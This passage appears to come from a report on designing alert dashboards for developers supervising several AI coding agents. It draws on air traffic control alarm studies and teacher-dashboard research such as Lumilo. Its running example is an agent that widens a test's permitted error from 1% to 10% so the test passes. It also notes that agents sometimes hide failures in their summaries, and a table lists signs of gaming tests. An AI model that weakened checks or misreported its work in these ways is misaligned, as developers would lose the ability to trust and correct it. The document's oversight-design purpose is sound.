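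Allendoerfer and colleagues worried that so many useless alerts would cause a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had too many false alerts respond slowly or not at all to true ones. They couldn't tell from their data whether this had happened, because nothing went wrong in any of the cases they examined.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether frequent false alerts were linked to worse responses to true ones. They used radar tracks for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how quickly. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered, respond to true alerts more slowly, or have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

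The two studies are compatible because an alert can be true but unnecessary if the controller has already seen the problem. In the same radar room, 47% of alerts could be false and more than 80% unnecessary. More importantly, controllers watch the traffic themselves, and both studies found that they often acted before the alert. The alerts were therefore a backup that controllers could distrust without much risk.

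The reassuring result comes from a comparison of only five facilities, which could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) note in *Signal Design Handbook* that it also covered only conflict alerts. They cite an incident report suggesting that false warnings of runway collisions may make airport tower controllers less responsive to other alerts.

A developer with several agents can't count on the protection that controllers have, because nobody is watching the other three agents while the developer works with one. If the developer dismisses a true alert about the loosened test, the mistake will probably remain until somebody reviews the finished work or the report fails in use. So the fact that controllers tolerate bad alerts is weak evidence that supervisors of agents would cope with the same number.

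### When nearly every alert is false

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much worse alert system in the upper airspace of West Africa. It produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, and experienced controllers judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system mistook one aircraft for two because it failed to match the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft itself broadcast. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. The remaining false alerts involved two aircraft at a safe distance from each other, and Diack and colleagues trace these mainly to controllers who closed a flight's record just before it left their airspace.

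Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said false alerts increased their workload and 38% said they reduced their situation awareness. Some (27%) said they usually just inhibited the alerts, while the rest analysed them before acknowledging them. These are yes-or-no opinions from a small group, and two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers would miss a real conflict. No incident occurred, possibly because the controllers had other, more accurate alerts to help them anticipate conflicts.

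The system averaged less than one of these alerts a day, but its main problem was that they were almost never true. A low alert rate is therefore not enough to make people take alerts seriously.

### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

People can depend on an alert system in two ways. Compliance means acting when there is an alert, and reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, but Ruskin and colleagues cite several experiments in which each kind of error reduced both.

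In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe compared two alert thresholds in separate experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert helped the pilots find the dangerous ones. In the first experiment, the standard alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 aircraft. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

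The false alarms had a small cry-wolf effect. In some conditions pilots took about a second longer to respond, out of around nine seconds, but they weren't slower overall. With the lower threshold, they also separated dangerous aircraft from harmless ones far more accurately. Their error on the joystick task was 11% lower, presumably because they trusted the alert to catch most problems and spent less time checking the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain why accuracy improved so much, and the two thresholds were tested on different people.

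In a dissertation, Colcombe found the reverse for the second task, with more false alarms leading to worse joystick control and less accurate memory. The two results may differ because a lower alert threshold has opposite effects. People need to check less between alerts but are interrupted more often, and which effect is larger could vary with the task.

Alerts about agents would be false far more often than alerts at either threshold. About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were true, compared with 4% in the example of 10,000 actions. Wickens and Colcombe warn that a minor cry-wolf effect could grow when harmful events are very rare and well under half of all alerts are true. The effect can be severe in hospitals. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms.

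Allendoerfer and colleagues also use a rule of thumb from a review of experiments that if automation is less than about 70% reliable, people who depend on it would do better without it. They conclude that conflict alerts, more than 80% of which are unnecessary, fall far below that threshold. But in experiments such as Wickens and Colcombe's, reliability means the share of all cases the system gets right, including those where it correctly raises no alert. By that measure, the agent detector is 98% reliable even though 96% of its alerts are false. A designer therefore can't use the 70% rule to decide whether such a detector is worth having, and has to compare the time spent checking alerts with the harm prevented by catching mistakes.

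Distrust of one automated aid can also spread to others. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe experiments in which people used eight aids, one of which made errors. People quickly lost trust in the other seven, although those were still perfect. Adding one poor detector to a dashboard with several good ones may therefore make the dashboard worse.

### Removing useless alerts

If most false alarms share a cause, adjusting the threshold is a crude way to reduce them. In the West African system, one fault in combining position data produced 82% of the alerts, and a higher threshold would not have repaired it. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend that each facility regularly check its records for places where controllers keep suppressing alerts. A dashboard could count dismissed alerts by detection rule and by project. If most of them concern test files that a code generator rewrites, the developer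 should exempt those files and keep the rule elsewhere.

A short delay removes alerts about problems that resolve themselves. The FAA's Conflict Probe, which warns en route controllers about conflicts between aircraft, adjusts its delay to the probability of a conflict. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, the probe warns 20 minutes ahead if a conflict is certain and 10 minutes ahead at the lowest probabilities. The warning time varies roughly linearly between those limits, so a conflict with an even chance of happening appears about 15 minutes ahead. Waiting helps because the forecast improves as the aircraft get closer.

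An agent dashboard could also wait longer before raising an alert when the evidence is weak and the possible damage is easy to reverse. If an agent disables a test, the dashboard might wait two minutes to see whether the agent restores it, but it shouldn't wait if the agent is about to delete a database.

### Graded urgency and likelihood

A single alert level makes a trivial problem look and sound like a serious one. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed three levels for conflict alerts, based on how soon the aircraft would get too close. At the lowest level, the letters "CA" would flash slowly in red above the aircraft's label. At the middle level, the whole label would flash slowly and a slow, low tone would sound. At the highest level, the label would flash fast and the tone would be fast and high. Most alerts would be at the lowest level, so controllers would rarely hear the fast, high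 tone and would have less reason to ignore it.

Most evidence for graded urgency comes from other settings. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a study of car collision alerts in which graded alarms improved steering and reduced skids, and note that air traffic control has not yet adopted them. They recommend four levels: immediate danger, a risk that will soon need action, information that may need action, and equipment faults.

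A likelihood alarm shows how likely a problem is, not how urgent it is. An agent may be certain to miss a deadline next week, or have a one in ten chance of deleting customer data in the next minute. Showing the likelihood should help people decide when to interrupt what they are doing, and some experiments have found that it does. Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit when they compared an ordinary alert with one that had an extra level for aircraft passing close to the three-mile limit. Pilots detected conflicts no better overall with the extra level. In the first experiment their joystick error was 7% higher, and in the second they were less accurate when the joystick task was difficult. According to Colcombe's dissertation, likelihood alerts also did not offset the harm from a lower alert threshold.

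One possible reason is that a "maybe" gives a busy person another decision to make. The pilots got it for the aircraft that were hardest to judge, and they still had to look at the display. A "maybe" about an agent would probably help more if it came with the evidence. A developer who reads "may have weakened a test" has to investigate, while "changed the permitted error from 1% to 10% in the totals test, and has edited six files since" may be enough for a decision. Until better evidence appears, it seems sensible to grade agent alerts mainly by urgency, and to have the system use likelihood to decide whether and when to raise them.

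### When to use sound

Sound reaches a person who is looking elsewhere, which makes it useful but easy to overuse. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots detected conflicts more accurately with a spoken alert than with a coloured border, and their joystick control was no worse. In the second experiment, which had more alerts, speech improved accuracy only slightly, and joystick error was about 5% higher with it, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Spoken alerts may therefore start to disrupt other work as they become more frequent.

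People also find ways to block sounds they dislike. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation that found someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. They advise reducing nuisance alerts before making any alert more noticeable, because louder useless alerts irritate people more. A developer can silence a dashboard by closing the tab or turning off notifications, which is much easier than it is for a controller to silence a radar display. Sound is best kept for the few alerts that can't wait until the developer next looks at the screen.

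### Suppression that expires

People learn to ignore useless alerts they can't switch off, but an alert switched off permanently won't return when the situation gets worse. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that silenced or suspended alarms have led to some missed conflicts. They recommend suppression that works like a snooze button, as do Allendoerfer and colleagues. In the earlier proposal, a suppressed conflict alert might return after 20 seconds if the problem persists, or when the aircraft are 45 seconds from getting too close instead of the usual 75. Nobody could suppress an alert that already met the stricter condition.

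When a controller suppresses a conflict alert in the system now used in US terminal facilities, the flashing and sound stop but a red marker stays beside the aircraft. The system lifts the suppression only once the aircraft are too close together, which is late for a warning.

Facilities can also suppress conflict alerts throughout an area where they are usually unnecessary. The FAA then fully reviews 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered an alert there. If the review finds that an alert would have been appropriate, the area loses its exemption. This would be a good rule for agents too. A developer who turns off test alerts for a prototype could see a fifth of the suppressed cases at the end of the day. The exemption could end automatically if one of those cases mattered, or when the prototype became part of a real product.

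The case for making snoozes expire is persuasive, but it relies more on incident reports and practical reasoning than on experiments. The right snooze durations for agents are unknown. Twenty seconds suits aircraft, but a developer reviewing code may need 15 minutes.

### Grouping and alert rates

Some bursts of alerts have a single cause. If a shared test server fails, six agents may report errors within a minute, and six separate alerts would make one problem look like six. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest one visual summary of all the signals from the same hazard, with a single sound. A dashboard could group alerts that name the same server, file or error message and arrive within a few minutes of each other, and list the affected agents underneath. An agent that responds differently should still get its own alert, for example if it starts deleting tests to get around the server failure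 while the other five stop.

ISA 18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard for industrial plants, defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. That rate is a sign of failure rather than a target, and it would be far too high a limit for alerts from agents. If each alert took a developer two minutes to check, ten would take 20 minutes.

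It is better to base the limit on the developer's time. Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions an hour. At the middle threshold from the earlier table, the detector would raise about 21 alerts an hour, and checking them would take 42 minutes. That is a utilization of 70% before the developer answers any questions or reviews finished work. At the high threshold, the detector would raise fewer than two alerts an hour but miss four in ten harmful actions.

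The developer can use both thresholds instead of choosing one. Actions that pass the high threshold raise an alert immediately. Those that pass only the middle one leave a silent note next to the relevant lines, which the developer sees when reviewing the finished work. Checking a note at that point should take less than two minutes because the developer is already reading that code. However, three of the nine detectable problems will be caught later, and that delay is acceptable only for changes that are easy to reverse.

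### An alert scheme for agents

The table adapts the four levels from air traffic control to AI agents. The times are starting points for a trial.

| Level | What triggers it | What the developer sees or hears | When it ends or returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | The agent is about to do something that nobody can undo and the developer has not authorised | The agent pauses; a message and a sound | Ends when the developer decides; no snooze |
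| Soon | A question is holding up other tasks, or the agent keeps building on a suspicious change | A mark at the top of the list; one quiet sound if nobody opens it within 5 minutes | Snoozes for 15 minutes; returns earlier if another task stalls or the change spreads |
| Later | The agent has finished, has a question that holds up only its own work, or has just made a suspicious change | A silent mark in the list | Ends when the developer deals with it or the agent reverses the change; moves up if delay becomes costly |
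| Record | Harmless warnings, or errors from which the agent has recovered | Nothing, except a count in the log | The developer reviews a sample each week |

Top-level alerts will usually be approval requests, and they should be rare. If an agent's task includes sending routine emails, the developer should authorise those in advance so that they don't raise an alert each time.

In the opening example, the question about customer records belongs at "Soon" because a second task depends on the answer. The finished page layout belongs at "Later", and the upgrade agent's harmless warnings belong at "Record", even if they appear in red in its window. The loosened test starts at "Later", but moves up to "Soon" if, after two minutes, the agent hasn't restored the test and is still making changes that depend on the loosened version. The more the agent builds on that version, the longer repairs take,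 so urgency here depends on how fast the damage is growing.

The scheme should also account for what the developer is doing. An alert should make no sound if the developer already has that agent's changes open, and it should disappear if their next instruction deals with the problem. These rules would remove many alerts of the kind that controllers receive after they have already acted. But opening a window shouldn't be enough to cancel an alert, because a developer who only glances at the changes may miss the changed test.

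Dismissals alone are a poor guide to whether the scheme works. Developers may dismiss an alert because it is useless, because they have already acted, or because they have stopped reading alerts. A program that learned from every dismissal could therefore hide the most serious alerts. Asking developers for a one-click reason on a small sample of dismissals would help. To find problems that the alerts missed, someone has to inspect some of the actions that raised no alert.

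True alerts may be too rare in ordinary use to show whether developers still respond to them. A team could plant a few known faults, such as loosened tests, in a practice project that also produces a realistic number of false alarms. It could then measure how many faults developers catch, and how quickly, under the scheme and under a single alert level. The trial would have to run for several days, because developers need time to learn how often the alerts are wrong.

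## How much a dashboard should interpret

A developer who gets an alert about a changed test still has to work out why it changed and what to do. A dashboard can help by explaining the change or suggesting a response. Education researchers have studied how much of this teachers' dashboards should do, first with invented classes on a screen and later in real lessons.

### Three levels of support

*Developing dynamic dashboards for facilitating classroom orchestration* (Goss, Dey and colleagues) describes orchestration as managing a lesson's activities, materials and pace for individual students, groups and the whole class at once. *Teacher Orchestration Load* (Amarasinghe, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "orchestration load" for the attention this takes. In a class of 15 pairs, one pair may be stuck on the maths while in another, one student does all the work and the other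 watches, yet both pairs can look busy from across the room.

Dashboards can give teachers three levels of help. A mirroring dashboard displays data about each group and leaves the teacher to interpret it and decide what to do. An alerting dashboard also compares the data with how the work should be going and marks any group that falls short. An advising dashboard also explains the problem or suggests a response. Some software goes further and sends the group a prompt itself. The table shows how each level might present a pair of students who can't add fractions because they haven't learned to find a common denominator.

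| Level | What the teacher sees | What the teacher still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Charts for every pair; for this one, the number of attempts climbs with each exercise and one skill bar is short | Spot the pair, find the cause, choose a response |
| Alerting | The same charts, with an exclamation mark beside this pair | Find the cause, choose a response |
| Advising | The charts, the mark, and a note that the pair seems to lack the skill of finding common denominators | Judge whether the note is right, choose a response |

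This note explains the problem without recommending anything. Other advising dashboards also suggest what to do, such as going over common denominators again. Researchers call both kinds "advising" or "guiding", but a teacher may welcome an explanation and still resent an instruction.

### Spotting a problem and understanding it

*What information should CSCL teacher dashboards provide* (van Leeuwen, Rummel and van Gog, 2019) compared all three levels in an experiment with 53 trainee and newly qualified primary teachers in the Netherlands. (CSCL stands for computer-supported collaborative learning.) Each participant used one kind of dashboard to judge eight invented classes, each with five pairs of students working on fractions. The dashboards showed six measures for each pair: exercises completed, attempts per exercise, signs of guessing, how much each student talked, mastery of three skills,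 and activity over time.

In six of the classes, one pair had a problem, such as being stuck, arguing, or leaving the work to one student. In the other two, every pair was working normally. Participants had up to seven minutes to study the dashboard before naming the pair with the problem, if there was one, and classifying the problem as cognitive, social or both. They also explained their reasoning and rated their effort and confidence.

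Van Leeuwen and colleagues scored a sample of the explanations in several ways. The evidence score was the number of measures the participant mentioned. The "stance" score was 1 for a plain description, 2 for a judgement without reasons, 3 for a judgement with reasons, and 4 for a judgement that also ruled out another explanation.

| Average result | Mirroring | Alerting | Advising |
|---|---|---|---|
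| Classes judged correctly, of 8 | 6.50 | 6.82 | 7.11 |
| Type of problem as intended | 69.5% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Seconds per class | 59 | 60 | 69 |
| Effort to find the pair (1 to 9) | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.07 |
| Evidence: measures mentioned | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Stance (1 to 4) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Participants given advice offered more interpretation and cited less evidence than those given plain data. Both effects were large, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of 1.96 for stance and 0.98 for evidence.

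The experiment may have missed a real effect on detection. The gap between 6.50 and 7.11 is about 0.6 of the typical spread in scores, and an experiment with 18 people per group can easily miss a difference that size. There was also little room to improve on 6.5 out of 8. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think the layout already helped people find the right pair by letting them compare all five on the same measure and pick the odd one out.

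The stance result also has a weakness, because the experiment can't distinguish participants who understood the problem better from those who copied a good explanation. The advice contained a judgement with reasons, so a participant who only repeated it would have scored 3.

Some participants clearly did not just follow the advice. In one class, the advice attributed a pair's off-task behaviour to a cognitive problem. Only 17% of the participants who read that advice classified the problem as purely cognitive, compared with 41% across all three groups. The disagreement was mostly over how to interpret the students' talk. The dashboard measured how much they talked but not what they talked about, so a noisy pair could be chatting, quarrelling or discussing fractions. Several participants wanted to walk over and listen.

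This independence led to mistakes. The exclamation marks were always right, and the two classes without a problem had none, so anyone who simply followed the marks would have judged all eight classes correctly. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people second-guess perfect advice. It doesn't show how they would cope with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### When time is short

Teachers can rarely study a screen for a minute or more during a lesson. In *Comparing teachers' use of mirroring and advising dashboards*, Van Leeuwen and Rummel (2020) compared only those two levels and found that teachers with advice identified the problem group more often, with less effort and more confidence. These teachers usually began with the group the dashboard had marked, then looked at as many others as they could. Teachers without advice began with overviews of the class, and some ran out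 of time before they reached the individual groups.

A report from 2022 links the benefit to time pressure. The task was again to judge eight invented classes, but the 35 participants had only 50 seconds for each. Those with the advising dashboard judged 7.50 classes correctly on average, compared with 6.65 for those with the mirroring one (*d* = 0.99). They also rated their effort lower (2.8 versus 4.5 out of 9) and their confidence higher (7.9 versus 6.7 out of 10). The 2020 and 2022 reports are similar enough that they may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

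The accuracy scores are weaker evidence for the role of time pressure than they first appear. Participants with plain data did no worse in 50 seconds (6.65) than others had done with seven minutes (6.50). The advantage of advice was 0.61 classes without time pressure and 0.85 with it, but the samples are too small to distinguish the two figures. The time limit may have made little difference partly because it was only slightly shorter than the 59 seconds that people with the mirroring dashboard had chosen to take. The change in effort was clearer. Advice reduced effort by about half a point in the first experiment and by nearly two points under the time limit.

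A busy developer can therefore expect advice to make looking for problems less tiring and perhaps slightly more accurate, but it may not make it faster. Without a tight time limit, participants with advice took at least as long as those without it, because they read the advice and then checked the other pairs anyway.

### From invented classes to real lessons

In *Orchestration tools to support the teacher during student collaboration*, van Leeuwen and Rummel (2019) reviewed earlier research and found mostly small, exploratory studies of mirroring tools, whose findings conflicted on whether the tools improved teaching. One comparison that van Leeuwen and colleagues cite favours alerts. Teachers' feedback had a significant effect on students' achievement only when the dashboard alerted teachers to groups, and not when it just displayed data.

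*Studying teacher withitness in the wild* (Kasepalu, Chejara and colleagues, 2023) covers all three kinds of support. "Withitness" is an educators' word for knowing what is going on in a class and acting on it. The study involved 24 teachers at six Estonian schools, with 1 to 35 years of experience. Their students discussed a question in groups of four and wrote a joint text on their laptops, and each teacher had three to eight groups. All 24 teachers taught a lesson without a dashboard, 19 taught one with a mirroring dashboard, and 12 taught one with alerts and guidance added.

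The mirroring dashboard showed who spoke after whom, a word cloud for each group, and how often each group edited its text. In the third condition, a machine-learning model rated how well each group was working together based on 30-second stretches of speech and writing. When a rating was low, a researcher handed the teacher a paper note that named the problem and suggested a response.

| | No dashboard | Mirroring | Alerts and guidance |
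|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Workload (raw TLX, 0 to 100) | 35.6 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| Teachers who intervened | 11 (46%) | 14 (74%) | 4 (33%) |
| Teachers who helped a group manage its own work | 1 | 5 | 3 |

To measure awareness, Kasepalu and colleagues asked teachers during the lesson whether statements such as "All groups will finish the task in time" were true, and checked the answers against recordings, observations and finished work. Without a dashboard, teachers felt confident but were no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. They did best with the mirroring dashboard. The measure is coarse because it uses only three statements. Teachers in a pilot had found a list of twelve too disruptive, so Kasepalu and colleagues cut it to four, and later dropped one because they could not check the answers.

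Guidance had the clearest effect on workload, which was significantly lower than with mirroring alone. Teachers also felt less frustrated and more successful. One said that in the turmoil of a lesson "the mind can sometimes just go blank", and that the suggestions were useful to fall back on.

Yet teachers who received guidance acted on it less than expected. Kasepalu and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would lead more teachers to help groups work together, but only a third of teachers intervened at all, though the differences between the conditions fell just short of significance. One teacher received five alerts with suggestions, nodded, took notes and went on reading the students' texts. Four of those who held back said they would have stepped in if the rating had stayed low for longer. Four others found the suggestions useful but needed time to work out how to use them, and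 planned to do so in a later lesson.

These teachers may have been right to wait, since students can learn from sorting out their own difficulties. They may also have felt that the system was already handling the difficulties. The study did not measure what students learned, so it can't settle this. Its comparisons are also uneven. Some teachers missed a condition because of technical problems, and three who intervened with the mirroring dashboard had already seen the guidance in an earlier lesson. The teachers who received paper suggestions also had a researcher watching the groups for alerts, which may itself have been a relief to them.

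For a developer, a lower workload combined with fewer interventions is a warning sign. An agent that keeps building on a loosened test doesn't benefit from being left to struggle. If a new dashboard makes developers feel more successful while they correct fewer agents, somebody has to check whether the agents needed less correction.

### Lumilo

The best evidence that a teacher's dashboard can improve students' learning comes from Lumilo, a pair of glasses for teachers whose students work with tutoring software. The software guides each student through a problem step by step while the teacher walks around to help. Lumilo displays symbols in the teacher's field of view, so the teacher doesn't have to look down at a tablet. The symbols show, for example, which students are idle, guessing quickly, avoiding hints or trying repeatedly without progress.

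In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) asked five maths teachers which superpowers they would want in class. All five wanted to see students' thought processes, meaning the steps that lead from one line of working to the next. They were less interested in whether a student had truly mastered a skill, although software reports often centre on such estimates. Some explained that seeing a faulty step would show them where to redirect the student, while a mastery percentage gave them less to act on.

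The same three researchers tested Lumilo in 2018 with 286 middle school students and 8 teachers in 18 classes. Some classes had ordinary lessons with the tutoring software. In others the teacher wore glasses with basic monitoring but without the advanced analysis of learning and behaviour. In the rest the teacher wore the full version. Students learned more with the full version than in either other condition.

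The education magazine Tes reports that teachers with Lumilo also spent more time on students who had started with lower ability, and that the gap between weaker and stronger students narrowed. The glasses may have helped by pointing out students whom teachers would otherwise have overlooked. Teachers told Holstein that they depended on cues that were easy to miss, and The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers* quotes him as saying that many people assume the students who most need help are "least likely to raise their hand". If that assumption is right, a teacher who responds to raised hands will spend too much time on students who need less help.

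More than half of the gain also appeared with the basic glasses, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*, which calls them "turned-off" although they still gave the teacher some data. Students were also less likely to cheat the software with either version. Holstein and colleagues suggest that students worked harder because they knew the teacher was monitoring them. An AI agent that has no information about a dashboard can't be motivated by it, so only the further gain from the analysis, less than half of the total, is relevant to designers of agent dashboards.

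That further gain still matters because it shows interpretation improving results, not just a supervisor's impressions. Lumilo's software sorted a stream of answers and hint requests into categories such as "persisting without progress", and left the teacher to decide what to do. The experiment was smaller than the number of students suggests, because the glasses change what a teacher does and there were only eight teachers. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) presents the field results as a rare demonstration of people and AI working together successfully in a real setting.

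These results don't show whether advice on what to do would have added anything. To find out, IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, is funding Lumilo 2, a successor that adds decision support. The project will study the effects of awareness and decision support separately and together. Other recent work uses more kinds of data. For example, in *Integrating multi-modal learning analytics dashboard in K-12 education*, Possaghi, Vesin and colleagues (2025) studied a school dashboard that combines several sources to support teachers' decisions.

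### Teachers want to keep control

Before the experiment with the 50-second limit, the researchers interviewed ten primary teachers about drawings of classrooms with different dashboards. Most accepted mirroring, but their views on alerts and advice varied. Nearly all the objections concerned control. Teachers wanted to make the final decision themselves, and several asked what the advice was based on. They also thought they had information about their students that the software lacked.

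The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2021) gives good reasons for that last belief. A student the software classes as a poor performer may be ill, helping a classmate or struggling with a slow connection, and a teacher can often tell by looking.

The interviewed teachers objected less when the class in the drawing became hectic. Most even accepted software that would temporarily prompt the groups automatically so that the teacher could finish explaining something to one group. The researchers recommend letting teachers switch the higher levels of support on and off.

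Goss and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked middle school science teachers to assemble a dashboard from 15 possible functions. For a lesson on a difficult concept, all seven teachers whose choices were counted wanted software to report trends in the answers to multiple-choice questions. Only three wanted the plain breakdown of answers. Suggestions about how to teach were less popular. Three of the seven chose them for that lesson, and none of six chose them for a lesson built around group work.

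Goss and colleagues conclude that a dashboard should give teachers information they can act on, such as "two students in Group 1 are stuck", and leave out orders such as "go to Group 1 now". They base this on the preferences a few teachers stated while looking at mock-ups, which doesn't prove that orders would work badly. But the conclusion fits the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which robot operators who chose their own next task marked victims faster than those directed by software.

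Exercising control takes effort. A case study compared two programs for running group activities. PyramidApp leads the class through stages the teacher sets up beforehand, while EthicApp lets the teacher change the activity as it runs. Teachers had a lower workload with PyramidApp. A developer who can adjust everything about every agent will likewise devote more attention to doing so.

### What an agent dashboard should interpret

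A dashboard needs to interpret more for someone supervising agents than for someone supervising the students in these experiments. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' participants could find a struggling pair by comparing it with four others doing the same exercises. Someone supervising four agents with four different tasks can't make that comparison. Twenty failed attempts may be normal for an agent looking for the cause of a slow report but a sign of trouble for one fixing a page layout. The dashboard would have to supply a standard for each task, for instance from records of similar tasks.

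The developer also sees less than a teacher, who can check a doubtful note by walking over and listening for half a minute. To check one, the developer may have to read several hundred lines of changes. But the developer knows better than any software what the work is for and which shortcuts are acceptable. This suggests that the dashboard should describe what the agent did and how that differs from the instructions, and leave the developer to judge whether it is all right.

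The agent that loosened a test shows what each level would add. With mirroring, the edit is one line in a long list of actions. With alerting, a mark appears beside the agent. An advising dashboard could display a note like this:

- **Observed:** The totals test failed twice. The agent then raised the permitted error from 1% to 10%, and the test passed.
- **Possible meaning:** The agent may have weakened the test to get past it. The instructions don't mention changing tests.
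- **Possible response:** Ask the agent to restore the test and explain the original failure.

The developer can check the first line against the log. The second is a guess and should be worded as one. The third, a suggestion, could stay hidden until the developer opens it, because people seem to value suggestions less than explanations and a suggestion is useless if the guess behind it is wrong. Participants given advice cited less evidence than those given plain data, so a dashboard that interprets has to make the evidence easy to reach. The note should therefore link directly to the changed lines.

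A program should build the note from the agent's recorded actions rather than from the agent's own summary. The summary is easier to obtain, but agents sometimes conceal failures in their summaries, and a note based on one would leave out those failures too.

How much of the note to show can depend on how busy the developer is. A one-line explanation for each agent saves effort when six are waiting, but when only one is, the developer can form their own view of the changes before reading the dashboard's guess. The developer should be able to change this setting, as teachers asked to do with theirs. Suggestions about how to work differently, such as writing clearer instructions, can wait until the end of the day, since several teachers in Kasepalu and colleagues' study could not use new ideas in the middle of a lesson.

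The dashboard should show the evidence without an explanation when the data fit several causes equally well, as the amount of talk did in the fractions experiment. An agent that has been silent for ten minutes may be running a long test or may be stuck, so the dashboard should say "no output for 10 minutes; similar tasks pause for 2" rather than "stuck". It should also leave out the explanation when past explanations of the same kind have often been wrong. The dashboard can count how many the developer rejected, but this count will miss errors if the developer tends to accept whatever they read. For an action that nobody can undo, the dashboard should show the exact command and its target, even if it also gives an explanation.

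### Finding agents that never ask for help

An agent that has drifted from its instructions may give no sign that it needs attention, just as a struggling student may never raise a hand. Lumilo looks for patterns in how students work instead of waiting for them to ask for help. The table lists patterns that Lumilo shows to teachers, with suggested counterparts for coding agents.

| Pattern in a student's work | Possible counterpart in an agent's work |
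|---|---|
| Idle | No actions for much longer than usual, and no question |
| Rapid attempts | A run of small edits, each followed by a test, with no attempt to find the cause of the failure |
| Abusing hints to get the answer | Copying the expected result from a test into the program |
| Avoiding hints | Guessing what an unclear instruction means instead of asking |
| Many errors after hints | Repeating a mistake that the developer has already corrected |
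| Persisting without progress | Retrying the same failing step in slightly different ways |
| Unusually low error rate | Tests that start to pass just after the agent has edited them |

The last pattern would flag the loosened test, but it would also flag an agent that had properly corrected a faulty test, so the dashboard should present any match as an observation for the developer to judge. Nobody has established how well these counterparts work. A team could try them on records of finished runs to see which appeared more often in the runs that went wrong.

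Several weak signs together may be more informative than any one of them. If an agent works from an unclear instruction, asks no questions and finishes much sooner than expected, the combination may justify checking its work, even though no single sign is alarming. The note should then list all the signs, because a single "risk" score would be as hard for the developer to act on as a mastery percentage was for the maths teachers.

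A team can judge these signs partly by how the developer spends time, as the Lumilo researchers did with teachers. Before adding the signs to the dashboard, the team reviews a sample of finished runs and calculates what share of the developer's checking time went to agents that had gone wrong. If that share doesn't rise once the dashboard shows them, the developer is still attending mainly to the agents that ask for attention.

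## Returning to an agent after an interruption

Suppose a developer returns after 40 minutes of other work to the agent that is supposed to make a slow report load faster. The developer has to recall the goal, a loading time below two seconds, and find out what has changed since they left, including the loosened test. They also have to recall what they and the agent decided and why, such as not to store old totals because the figures must be current. Finally, they need to know the next step, which was to compare the totals with last month's report.

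The developer knew much of this before leaving and can recover it partly from memory, but they can't remember changes that happened while they were away. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) therefore treats detecting changes as a separate stage of recovery, after recalling the task and before working out what the changes mean and how to respond.

### Resumption lag

The resumption lag is the time between leaving an interrupting task and starting on the original one again. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, explain it with a theory in which every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal determines what a person does next. In simplified form,

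activation = ln(n / √T)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the time since they formed it. A developer who thinks of a goal eight times in the first 4 seconds gives it an activation of ln(8/2), or about 1.4. If other work then takes up all the developer's attention, activation falls to 0.7 when the goal is 16 seconds old and to 0 when it is 64 seconds old. The second half of this loss takes 48 seconds, four times as long as the first.

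Cues add to a goal's activation. Without one, the interrupting task's goal would remain more active than the old goal because it is more recent. A cue can be anything the person associates with the old goal, such as the file they had open.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured how quickly 12 students resumed programming a simulated video recorder after an interruption. A second task, following a moving symbol with the mouse, repeatedly interrupted them. The first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work. In a second experiment, the lag before the first click rose from about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption to about 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. The lag rose quickly at first and began to level off when interruptions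 lasted somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds, as the theory predicts.

People can prepare for an interruption if they have a few seconds' notice. Trafton and colleagues had 17 people plan missions for simulated tanks and interrupted each of them 30 times, for about 30 seconds at a time. Eight of the participants got an 8-second warning, during which the controls froze. Judging by what participants said aloud, those with a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, and those without one prepared for 3.1. Most of the preparation (62%) was about what to do on returning. In the first session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about 4 seconds, half the length of the warning itself. The unwarned group later caught up through practice.

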